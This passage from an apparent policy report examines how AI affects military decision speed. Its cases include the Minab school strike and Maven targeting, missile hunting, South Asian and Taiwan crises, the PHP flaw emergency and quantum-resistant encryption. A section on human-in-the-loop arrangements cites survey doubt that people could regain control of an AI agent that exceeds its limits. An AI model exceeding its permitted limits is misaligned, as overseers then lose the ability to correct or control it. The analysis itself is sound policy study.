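It is therefore unlikely that the missile was aimed at the base and missed. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded the school was the intended point of impact. The New York Times (2026) had reported in March that Centcom officers created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Cooper nevertheless told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base, which is hard to reconcile with the images of a separate, fenced site.

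The database behind the error, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people often have to type in changes. Congress's audit office criticised its "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, staff needed more than a year to update several thousand old targets there. Keeping records current is slow work that has to happen before a crisis, and working faster in the last week cannot make up for neglecting it.

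### Checks that could have caught the error

American targeting doctrine includes an optional vetting step, in which officials re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look at any new imagery. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. Bloomberg also reported that Centcom did vet targets before the war, so either the vetting missed the school or the school was not properly vetted.

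CNN reported, citing three people familiar with the decisions, that the targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway. Two of the three sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" in the rush to build target lists, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report, which Straight Arrow News summarises in *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

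Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm might have provided another check, but nobody from it reviewed the site. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most such teams, and Centcom's had shrunk from ten people to one. These reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and the officials who spoke to Bloomberg could not say whether one would have raised doubts.

### Whether AI played a part

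In the first weeks after the strike, most officials who spoke to reporters blamed people. *The New York Times* quoted officials who thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported the same view from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. The record supports their view, since it was wrong years before anyone entered it in Maven. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places Minab alongside earlier American strikes that killed civilians, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan. That strike killed at least 42 people two years before Project Maven began.

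By September, however, officials who described the Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg listed excessive reliance on AI among several causes. They said some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it was unclear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had failed.

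Both accounts can be true. If staff took the absence of an alert to mean that the record had been checked, the software could have contributed to the mistake while working as designed. This would be a form of automation bias in which people rely on the absence of a warning rather than on a machine's recommendation. This explanation is harder to reconcile with CNN's report that commanders overrode warnings. The warnings may have been in the databases but not in Maven, or different people may have seen different screens, but the reports do not include enough detail to tell.

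They also do not establish that AI picked the school. Bloomberg reported that staff fed the site into Maven and that it "emerged" as a recommended target, which could mean either that an algorithm ranked it highly or that a planner chose it. Klare calls AI's role in the strike unclear.

There is better evidence that haste was a contributing cause. The officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. But earlier reviews of the building, done before the war and without that time pressure, had also failed to correct the record. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to compare the record with a recent photograph.

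Such a comparison would not have needed much time. In a hypothetical case, 50 analysts spending 30 minutes on each target could check 1,000 targets in one ten-hour day. A real check could take longer, but the United States was choosing when to start the war. No missile was in the air, so political leaders had set the deadline themselves and could have moved it.

Software might also have made the check faster. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these had already caught some anomalies. Other experts have suggested automatically comparing target lists with public sites such as Google Maps. The school had its own website, so a program that looked for one could have alerted someone to the problem, though that person would still have needed the time and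 authority to remove the target.

Even a low error rate produces more mistakes as the number of targets rises. If one record in a thousand were wrong and no later check caught it, a campaign against 100 targets would probably include no such mistakes, while one against 13,000 would include about 13. Nobody outside the government can calculate the real rate, because the Pentagon has not published the results of enough investigations.

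The Pentagon had still not released the Minab report in October. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to hold it until after the elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the investigation was continuing. The main findings therefore rest on unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift blame towards software, commanders or the agency that kept the database. The UN mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence".

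### Left of launch

The process used to find fixed sites in Iran could also help find missiles. "Left of launch" is a Pentagon term for disabling an enemy's missiles before they fire, by sabotage, cyberattack or a direct strike. The name refers to a timeline on which events before the launch appear to its left. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the term's public use to a 2014 memo by the heads of the US Army and Navy, who wanted cheaper ways to deal with missiles than shooting them down in flight. A 2019 Pentagon review put more emphasis on attacking launchers. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected at the time that this amounted to a first-strike capability, whatever the United States called it.

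Faster targeting helps most against launchers that move. Suppose a launcher parks for 90 minutes and an attacker's missile needs an hour to reach it. If staff take two hours to process a sighting, the missile will always arrive too late. If they take five minutes, they can hit any launcher they spot in the first 25 minutes of its stay. Cutting the five minutes to a few seconds extends that window by only about five minutes, because the missile still needs an hour to get there.

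An attacker would also have to destroy nearly every launcher, so a modest-looking improvement in targeting could make a small arsenal much less secure. If a country has 20 launchers and the attacker has an independent 90% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all of them is only about 12%, and on average two will survive. At 99% each, the chance of destroying all of them rises to about 82%. If retaliation from even one surviving launcher means a loss of 100, the first-strike formula from the section on deterrence theory shows that this improvement lowers the gain needed to justify an attack from about 720 to about 22.

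There is little sign that anyone is near such figures. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. The same article puts Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%, but that figure is from 2024 and the accuracy may well have improved since. Klare quotes target categories from the White House that include command posts, air defences and industrial sites, but these reveal little about how well American forces could hunt missiles on the move. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

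The fears of Chinese military researchers suggest that stability can suffer even before the technology works. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's AI centre, has called continuous AI monitoring of another state's nuclear forces an especially destabilising possibility.

Left-of-launch plans also change the evidence on which an attacker acts. Two kinds of sensor can confirm that a missile is in flight, but a missile still on the ground may be there for an exercise, for maintenance or as a bluff. Leaders therefore have to judge the other side's intentions, and do so earlier. This makes the kind of error that a false prior caused in the Bayes example more likely.

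Some companies sell predictions about those intentions. Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million contract with the US Air Force, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 with its Ambient product, and about 25,000 proved accurate, according to *The New Republic*. That 78% is an average over thousands of predictions, many of them perhaps easy, and does not show how often the software would be right about a nuclear attack. It therefore cannot be used to decide whether a prediction meets the 75% threshold at which country A would strike in the payoff example.

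The strongest argument for such tools is that they can show that an alarming movement is harmless. Rhombus officials told *Politico* that the company had helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear preparations. Rhombus sells the product it was describing, and neither government has publicly confirmed the account. The account is still plausible and, if true, would be a case where earlier knowledge gave leaders a reason to wait.

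### Four days between India and Pakistan

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles at sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and over the next four days the two nuclear-armed countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery.

Distance alone gives India and Pakistan little time to decide. Delhi and Islamabad are about 700 kilometres apart. The flight time of a ballistic missile on the path that needs least energy is roughly √(2R/g), where R is the distance and g is the acceleration due to gravity. This ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth. The result is a little over six minutes, plus the time the engines burn. On Blair's American schedule, staff would still be connecting the president's advisers when the warhead landed.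 Neither country is known to rely on launch on warning, so neither has to complete all of those steps in time, but their leaders could do little more with a warning than take shelter.

A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs 40 minutes to cover 100 kilometres, so a defender has more time to identify it than to identify a faster aircraft. Because drones usually carry no crew, losing one is also easier to tolerate, as the American players showed in the *Wargame of Drones*. However, dozens of small drones give air-defence crews many more objects to identify, and some may be sent to reveal where the radars are.

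In *AI Is Raising Nuclear Risks in South Asia*, Afzal (2026) argues that AI has begun to shorten the time available before a first strike, and takes the 2025 crisis as an early example. Surveillance drones tracked movement across the border in near real time. Afzal writes that, in at least one phase, rapid detection triggered faster alerts and left less time between seeing an activity and responding to it. This mechanism is plausible, but the article does not identify the phase, the AI system or the people who had less time. Ordinary cameras and radio links could have produced the same effect. Afzal also acknowledges that political leaders stayed in control. The case is therefore better evidence of fast surveillance than of AI reducing the time a government had to decide.

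An altered video appeared to show the Pakistani military's spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets, and some Indian news outlets repeated it before others exposed it. People also passed off old war footage and video game scenes as new attacks. Neither India nor Pakistan is known to have ordered a strike because of a fake. Fakes can still affect decisions indirectly, because a false report of a victory or a massacre can make it harder for a leader to stop fighting. They also take up officials' time, as they did in Chivvis and Kavanagh's Taiwan workshop.

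The fighting stopped on 10 May, after the senior officers in charge of each side's military operations spoke by telephone. Trump announced the ceasefire and said the United States had mediated it. Pakistan thanked him, while India insisted the two countries had settled the matter directly. Whichever account is right, people ended the crisis through hours of talks, and both governments tolerated uncertainty long enough for those talks to work.

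### Warning without understanding near Taiwan

A confrontation can also give governments plenty of warning while leaving the other side's intentions unclear. In May 2024, shortly after Taiwan's President Lai Ching-te took office, China held the Joint Sword-2024A military exercises around the island. Taiwan reported large numbers of Chinese aircraft and ships. Governments in the region could see the forces but could not be sure whether China was sending a political signal, practising coercion or preparing for war.

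Dennis Phua bases an argument on this episode in *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Sensors and software can detect and classify movements in seconds, but officials need longer to work out what another government means by them, because they have to compare explanations, consult allies and consider how their own moves will look. Leaders also need less confidence to take a precaution than to reach a conclusion, so they may raise readiness or send ships before they know what they are responding to.

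The opponent then sees those precautions and has to interpret them. Extra surveillance may look like a search for targets, and a meeting of allies like the start of a coalition. To slow this version of Schelling's spiral, Phua suggests that leaders ask whether a response is visible, whether they can reverse it, whether it commits them to anything, and whether it closes off other options. Reading more intelligence passes all four tests, but moving a fleet may fail several.

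A calculation with invented numbers shows why detecting the same movement sooner may not help much. Suppose officials see a 2% chance that China is about to attack. A large deployment would be certain before an attack, but there would also be a 50% chance of one for an exercise around a political event. Seeing the deployment therefore raises the probability of an attack only to about 4%. Suppose analysts then find stocks of blood and field hospitals near the coast, which would appear in 80% of real preparations and only 1% of exercises. This would raise the probability from 4% to about 77%. Software that looks for this second kind of evidence would help officials understand the situation far more than software that spots the ships an hour earlier.

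Phua states that the 2024 exercise "was not an AI crisis", and it ended without fighting, so it illustrates the argument but does not test it. China has also held further exercises of this type, which makes interpretation harder in a different way. Each one that ends peacefully gives observers a reason to expect that the next will too, so they could mistake the start of a real attack for another exercise.

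### Faster staffs and unhurried leaders

None of these cases provides public evidence that AI made a head of government decide faster. In the Iran case, political leaders ordered the assault and software helped staff carry it out. India's government took 15 days to respond to the killings near Pahalgam. Maven speeds up the steps between a commander's request and an order to a unit, which are far removed from the decision to go to war. In Defense One's account, Joshi finds "operational excellence" in the campaign but no explanation of how destroying the targets would achieve the war's aims. The war continued for more than a month after a day of more than 1,000 strikes.

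The effect may be greater on the leaders of the country under attack. American planners were looking for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and *The New Republic* reports that the joint campaign killed the supreme leader and much of the security cabinet. A government that expects such an opening attack will feel short of time even if its enemy's leaders deliberate for weeks. The conclusions that nuclear-armed governments drew from the campaign may matter more for stability than the minutes Maven saved, but those governments have little reason to publish them.

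Comparing this war with earlier ones cannot isolate what AI contributed, because the enemy, the weapons and the political orders all differed. Armed forces could learn more from an exercise in which matched groups of staff work through the same list of targets, with a few outdated records planted in it, and only some groups use Maven. Recording how long each group took and how many of the outdated records it caught would show whether Maven saved time by doing the checking or by leaving it out.

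## Interviews and planning records on shorter notice

The mistake at Minab began with a record that nobody had corrected for years. Planners who expect less notice of a crisis face the same difficulty, because staff can work faster in the last hours, but almost everything they need, including plans, equipment and trained people, must already exist. Interviews, a survey and the public record of two emergencies in late 2026 give some idea of how officials are coping.

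### What senior officials told OpenAI

For their February 2026 paper, Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior people in national security and experts on the economics of AI. They thank 18 people by name, including H. R. McMaster, a former US national security adviser; Jon Finer and Anne Neuberger, both former deputy advisers; Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary; Jack Shanahan, a retired general; and three leaders of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory.

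The interviewees warned that AI could leave less time for decisions and make war look cheap and free of risk. They also worried about their own organisations, and many thought the outcome would depend on whether armed forces could absorb AI into their doctrine and daily work. Danzig compared a force that cannot do this to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Another interviewee said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." On this view, officials have heard plenty about AI but do not quite believe what they have heard, so using AI themselves would help more than another briefing.

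Shanahan described the problem as "massive uncertainty", with leaders torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. None of the interviewees was confident that they could predict the future or that they knew the best course. Pruet and colleagues suspect that this uncertainty has produced a "false stability", in which governments put off costly changes because the experts disagree. They think the disagreement matters less than it seems, because much more capable AI might arrive in two years or in ten, and even ten years is a short time for institutions that change so slowly.

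The paper also connects response time to preventive war. A government that believes it could respond in time to a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack before it happens. The ability to adapt quickly is therefore valuable even if no breakthrough comes, because it makes waiting safer.

The interviews are good evidence of what some experienced Americans worry about, but they cannot show how common those worries are. The paper doesn't list the questions or explain how OpenAI chose the interviewees, and it attributes few of the warnings to named people. One of the 18 interviewees was OpenAI's chief economist. OpenAI sells AI, so complaints that governments adopt it too slowly suit the company's interests more than warnings about rushed decisions do.

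A later survey partly supports the interviews. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers collected from 111 practitioners between April and July. 87% had worked for the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience. Respondents ranked AI speeding up decision cycles beyond human command as the top military risk. They thought the biggest gaps in defenses against AI threats were institutional, including speed of response, legal frameworks and coordination.

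The survey also has a slant, because the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, supported it, and more than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Shanahan helped write the foreword, so the two projects are not fully independent. Still, a company that sells AI has different reasons to exaggerate than a group that warns about it, and both projects found officials worried about rushed decisions and slow institutions.

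### Moving work out of the crisis

Planners who expect less notice can do more of the work in advance, for example by preparing options. A staff might need twelve hours during a crisis to write a plan complete with legal advice, intelligence and draft orders, but only one hour to update an existing one.

The saving depends on how well the plan fits the crisis. Suppose a crisis can vary in ten respects, such as whether an ally is under attack or whether communications still work, and each has two possible values. That makes 1,024 possible crises. If all are equally likely, a staff with 20 finished plans has an exact match for about 2% of them. In the rest, someone must adapt a plan or use one that does not fit, and a deadline makes it tempting to use the plan unchanged. The surveys on nuclear strikes also showed that a list of options can strongly influence the person choosing from it. Staff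 can keep more freedom by preparing parts that many plans would need, such as legal advice and checked target records, and by always listing the option to wait.

Leaders can also delegate authority before a crisis. Brookings' *The implications of artificial intelligence for national security strategy*, an older essay by a former Pentagon official, observes that policymakers are more willing to do this when speed is vital, as in missile defence, or when a system may lose contact with its human controllers. Delegation saves the time it takes to reach a leader, but it increases the number of people who can make a serious mistake. If each official has a 1% chance of acting wrongly in a crisis, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one of ten will do so is nearly 10%.

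Delegation takes fewer choices away from a president if the delegated action is defensive and the authority expires. An officer who may shoot down incoming missiles leaves a president more choices than one who may bomb the launchers. The Brookings essay also warns that a flood of information may lead to indecision and micromanagement. A leader who can watch the battle live may start making decisions that he or she had deliberately delegated.

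More frequent exercises can reveal plans that do not fit and officers who do not know what they are authorized to do. They also give officials the direct experience of AI that the OpenAI interviewees wanted. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a paper by two researchers at the Pentagon's National Defense University, recommends wargames that examine how AI affects the pace of decisions, the threats commanders perceive and the options they notice.

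A staff that holds exercises two days a month gives up nearly a tenth of its working time. Large exercises can also look like preparations for an attack, as the Chinese ones around Taiwan did. People who have rehearsed one kind of crisis many times may mistake a different kind for it.

### Speed as a weapon

Most advice on short decision windows is about protecting one's own time, but Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, also considers taking time away from the enemy. Annett argues that armed forces should treat decision-making as a domain of war, like land or sea. A force could use AI to filter information, put options in order and commit faster, leaving an opponent with fewer and more predictable responses. Annett notes that the same methods "compress opportunities for political intervention".

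This could be an advantage once a conventional war has begun. Before a war, especially between nuclear powers, it could push an opponent into striking first, as deterrence theorists fear. Annett wants armed forces to measure both how they shape an enemy's behaviour and how well they can control escalation, but does not explain how a commander would know whether a cornered opponent was about to give in or to launch.

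The essay is more useful on when a person must step in. It describes three arrangements. A human "in the loop" approves each important action. A human "on the loop" lets the machine act but can intervene. A human "near the loop" influences the machine's aims and thresholds. Annett proposes shifting authority among these arrangements as tempo, uncertainty and the risk of escalation change.

In a dangerous and fast-moving crisis, however, the need for speed is a reason to limit human involvement, but the risk of escalation is a reason to increase it. A workable rule has to specify which takes priority. Speed could reasonably take priority when a ship is shooting down drones, and the risk of escalation should take priority when the target is another country's missile force. Staff need to settle this in advance, since arguing about who is in charge would use up the time the machine had saved.

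The rule also has to leave a person enough time for each case. Suppose a system takes 2,000 actions an hour. If it refers 1% of them to an officer, the officer has three minutes for each. If a more cautious rule refers 10%, the officer has 18 seconds. Respondents to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey had little confidence that a person could recover control once an AI agent exceeded its limits. Nearly half said it depended entirely on how the system was set up, and 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible.

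Haste can also affect the choice of software. Annett and Giordano warn that competition with other states makes institutions less tolerant of thorough evaluation and debate. An armed force may then buy tools to save time in a crisis without first finding out how they fail. Both essays give their authors' own views, and neither tests its proposals against a real or simulated crisis.

### The race to fix PHP

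Several of these adjustments came into use in October 2026, during an emergency involving PHP, a programming language used by about 71% of websites. On 1 August, the security company Calif found two critical flaws in PHP with the help of a language model, according to a Reuters account in BolNews' *Government websites go dark across Europe after AI uncovers critical PHP flaws*. The flaws could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. OpenAI independently reported them on the same day as Calif, according to Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026).

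The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (August 2026) sets out the normal plan for such a discovery. Developers keep the details private until they have a fix, because attackers can use the details at once and users cannot protect themselves without one. The plan worked for eleven weeks. Much of the timeline below comes from the foundation's account of how the plan then failed, reported in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). Other entries come from BolNews, Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, whose title is the flaws' nickname, and Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*.

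| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August | Calif finds the flaws |
| 16 October | The White House learns of them |
| 17 October | Someone tries to use them on an Amazon decoy server |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread online |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP moves the release of the fixes from 22 October to 14:00 on 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif posts a video of a working attack by mistake |
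| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scan by a tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The company Chainguard publishes software containing the fixes |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes |
| 26 October | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaws as exploited |

Developers had expected 82 days between discovery and release, but after the leak they had 23 hours. PHP had partly prepared for this. In an advance notice described in Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026), it urged administrators to get ready to install the fixes right away and said it might release them even earlier if details became public or attacks began. Help Net Security also advised administrators to list every place they ran PHP and find out who was responsible for updating it.

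Calif's video and Chainguard's early release arguably met that condition, but PHP kept to 14:00. An earlier release would have cut into the time distributors needed to package the fixes. Chainguard's customers could update more than six hours before everyone else, but attackers could compare the old and new software to work out what had changed. Giving many companies the fixes in advance made a fast response possible, but also allowed any one of them to end the secrecy.

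Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to The Standard's *Asian governments step up cyber defences after PHP flaw* (2026). Some of the activity was harmless, and about a third of the named scanning traffic that Fastly stored was labelled defensive by its senders.

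The US National Security Agency told organisations to patch immediately or disconnect. ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* reports that Britain's cyber agency gave similar advice. The Dutch digital identity service went offline. Belgium's foreign ministry took down its websites, although the national cybersecurity centre had recorded no attacks on Belgian sites. Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its guidance.

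Going offline is a good emergency option because a website's owner can do it at once and reverse it later. If a break-in would do 50 times as much harm as a day offline, disconnecting for the day is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in is above 2%. In the payoff example, country A needed to be more than 75% sure of an attack before it struck. A reversible precaution that does little harm makes sense on much weaker evidence than an act of war does.

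One security executive told Reuters to expect the "mass compromise of every vulnerable web server". Three weeks later there had been millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, and some experts thought the threat overblown. But the break-ins were serious. Hacktron reports that attackers took over 24 firewalls, two of which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how other attackers planted hidden access and destructive tools from 30 October. Nobody knows how many attacks the rapid patching and disconnections prevented, so the low count does not show that officials overreacted.

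AI exposed the flaws. It also made it easier to work backwards from a fix to an attack, which left less time to install the fix. People caused the leaks. Much of the remaining damage came from slow work that had been left undone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. Developers had known of the underlying memory problem since 2024, but work on it "stalled and restarted repeatedly over months". The PHP Foundation had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors.

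Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that no longer received regular fixes. PHP's developers offered minimal fixes for three of the older versions (*News Archive*, PHP, 2026), but many owners needed a larger upgrade they had put off for years. *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (Cybernews, 2026) reports that more than half of the exposed servers remained unpatched in mid-November. The best time for those owners to act was before Calif found anything. They also could not treat October as a one-off, because PHP fixed another 18 flaws on 19 November.

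### A faster switch to quantum-resistant encryption

Replacing a government's encryption takes far longer than patching a website. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any practical time but a large quantum computer could. So governments are moving to quantum-resistant, or post-quantum, methods.

In an AIwire (2024) interview, a representative of NIST, the US standards agency, cited estimates that a quantum computer able to break current encryption was 10 to 15 years away and said that the problem had to be solved that far in advance. This is because spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them later. The US schedule reflected this long lead time.

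| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Peter Shor publishes a quantum method for breaking common encryption |
| 2016 | NIST announces a competition to find replacements |
| 2022 | President Biden orders federal agencies to plan the switch |
| 2024 | NIST publishes the first standards |
| June 2025 | President Trump removes a Biden-era instruction to adopt them "as soon as practicable" |
| June 2026 | A new order sets a deadline for federal agencies |
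| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must be quantum-resistant |

The early entries come from Pruet and colleagues, who date the competition to 2015, and from The Washington Times' *Biden admin warns quantum computing is poised to break cryptographic security*. The 2024 and 2025 entries come from Hurley (2025), in *What is TLS 1.3*. Accounts of the 2026 order give different deadlines. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* gives a deadline of 2035, with earlier dates for the most valuable systems. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the order moved the deadline from 2035 to 2030. The 2030 deadline may apply only to the most valuable systems, in which case the two accounts would agree.

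Suppose a government's messages must stay secret for 20 years and a rival can break the old encryption in 2040. Switching to new encryption doesn't protect messages the rival has already copied, so every message sent under the old encryption after 2020 is at risk. Finishing the switch in 2030 instead of 2035 reduces the exposure from 15 years of messages to 10. But if AI helps the rival break the encryption in 2035, messages sent after 2015 are at risk, and even finishing the switch in 2030 leaves 15 years of them exposed.

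Two sets of AI findings put pressure on this schedule at the end of November. On the 30th, Anthropic published research in which an unreleased Claude model found a new quantum attack on some of the mathematics related to the new standards. The company said the attack did not break the standards in practice but made it somewhat less confident in their long-term security. Several AI companies had also privately told the US government about discoveries affecting encryption already in use, and nobody has published the details.

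On 2 December, 30 days before the purchasing rule was due to take effect, the NSA told the owners and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the switch. It asked them to list the encryption they use and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA also asked them to isolate and monitor any system they cannot fix right away. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption.

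The two messages are compatible, since a switch that takes years has to start well before the danger is immediate. But outsiders cannot judge whether the new urgency is proportionate to the danger, because the findings about current encryption are secret.

They can judge Anthropic's published work, and experts who reviewed it were reassuring. Free Press Journal reports that Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell thought an attack would need unrealistic amounts of computing power. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said Anthropic had found no better attack on the NIST standards themselves. Daniele Micciancio of UC San Diego warned against stopping the switch from older methods such as RSA, because breaking those takes far fewer quantum resources.

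Planners therefore have to replace the old encryption faster, even though they trust part of the new encryption slightly less. They can use a hybrid of two methods, so that an attacker has to break both. They can also make encryption easy to replace, which the NSA treats in its advice as no less important than its strength. An agency that can change methods in months needs less warning of the next discovery. It also avoids the main drawback of a prepared plan, which is having to guess in advance which method will fail.

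Organisations with little money may struggle to afford that flexibility. Pruet and colleagues had warned in February that organisations need many years to adopt new encryption and that AI's growing skill in mathematics might threaten even quantum-resistant methods. Less than ten months later, AI produced results that raised both problems at once.

### Fewer people to look ahead

The responses to the PHP and encryption emergencies both depended on slow preparation, which is the easiest kind to postpone. In *The Age of Unlearning*, Irdi (2026) argues that the United States has been cutting the offices that do this work. In 2025 the Pentagon closed its Office of Net Assessment, which had since the Cold War compared American and rival military strength over long periods. It later restored the office in a weaker and less protected form. Irdi also reports cuts of nearly 50% at the Office of the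 Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies. CISA, which helped manage both emergencies, shrank from about 3,400 staff to about 2,400 during 2025.

Irdi, a former Italian government official, blames politics and digital media for rewarding quick reactions over patience. Urgent problems then take attention from slower ones, such as ageing infrastructure and fragile supply chains. China is the main comparison. Irdi credits its long-term plans with progress in chips, electric cars and naval power, but also describes waste, debt and abrupt policy changes. Democracies can plan for decades too, as the Apollo programme and the American motorway network show.

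The essay is an opinion piece, and Irdi does not show that shrinking an office made any particular plan worse. The officials who made the cuts had their reasons, including wanting to streamline the Pentagon. The argument also does not depend on AI, though AI could worsen the crowding out by producing more emergencies.

Long-range work gets whatever time urgent requests leave, so modest changes in staffing or urgent work can have a large effect on it. Suppose an office has 12 analysts, six of whom handle urgent requests. If urgent work rises by half, it occupies nine analysts and leaves three for long-range work. If the office then loses two posts, only one analyst is left for long-range work, down from six.

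AI could also restore some of that time. If software let five analysts do the urgent work of nine, the reduced office would again have five people free to look ahead. But leaders who get answers in an hour instead of a week may ask more questions, which would keep the analysts as busy as before.

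## Forecasts and scenarios for long-term defence plans

Even an office with plenty of analysts has to guess how fast science will advance. Planners who write a weapons plan that runs for decades assume that certain tasks, such as finding a submarine in the open ocean, will stay difficult. They base this mostly on the past pace of research. If AI speeds up research, a design could be out of date long before the equipment wears out.

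### A century of progress in ten years

In the submarine example from OpenAI's paper, undersea sensing advances ten times faster from 2030, so by 2040 the science reaches the level it would have reached in 2130 at the old pace. Pruet and colleagues put this fifty years beyond the science expected when the last Columbia-class submarine retires, which implies a retirement date of around 2080.

If research runs s times faster from 2030, instead of ten times, the science once expected in 2080 arrives in the year 2030 + 50/s.

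| Speed of research from 2030 | Science once expected in 2080 arrives in | Science of 2040 matches the old pace's |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 2080 | 2040 |
| 1.5 times | 2063 | 2045 |
| 2 times | 2055 | 2050 |
| 5 times | 2040 | 2080 |
| 10 times | 2035 | 2130 |

Doubling the pace of research would still bring that science forward by 25 years, into the middle of the last boat's service. The worry about submarines therefore holds even if the speed-up is much smaller than the paper assumes.

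Whether AI-accelerated research would expose submarines depends on what the research finds. Nobody knows whether a century of sensing research at the old pace would make them easy to find. They might have become detectable by 2060 without AI, or they might stay hidden after 200 years of work.

The factor of ten is also more an ambition than a measurement. Pruet and colleagues quote the chief executive of Microsoft, who wants to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, the same factor. But they also cite a warning from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two researchers sceptical of rapid change, that AI could slow a field down by making good predictions from a wrong theory, which scientists then keep for longer. Pruet and colleagues concede that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it.

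### From a discovery to a detection network

Militaries might be able to find submarines magnetically, because a metal hull slightly disturbs the magnetic field around it. Superconductors (materials that carry current without resistance) make extremely sensitive magnetic detectors, but existing superconductors need intense cooling, which is awkward at sea. Pruet and colleagues report that AI shows promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, but that nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when they wrote.

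Even with a new material, engineers would still have to build a sensor that works among waves, passing ships and natural magnetic noise. A hull's magnetic signal weakens with roughly the cube of distance, so detecting it at ten times the range takes about a thousand times the sensitivity. To cover 10 million square kilometres of ocean without overlaps, a navy would need about 3 million sensors with a range of one kilometre, or about 32,000 with a range of ten. It would also have to get the sensors manufactured, place and power them, bring their data ashore, and have software that can follow a submarine long enough for a weapon to reach it.

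AI may speed up these steps by very different amounts. The durations below are invented.

| Step | Old pace (years) | Research 10 times faster | Research 10 times faster, later steps twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research up to a usable sensor | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Sea trials | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Manufacture | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Laying the network and learning to use it | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 22 | 12 |
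| Network works in | 2070 | 2052 | 2042 |

Speeding up research tenfold makes the whole process less than twice as fast. On these figures, a working network looks unlikely by 2040 but plausible before 2080, which is the date that matters to a navy choosing a hull today.

The other side can also use AI to hide. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), in a RAND report on future warfare, treat hiding versus finding as one of four competitions that AI could reshape. Navies can respond to better sensors fairly cheaply with decoys and new patrol routes, but a submarine's hull shape and machinery are largely fixed for forty years, while an opponent can replace its sensors every few years. As with the mobile missile launchers discussed earlier, an attacker would also have to find nearly every boat at sea at about the same time, because missing one or two would leave enough warheads to destroy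 dozens of cities.

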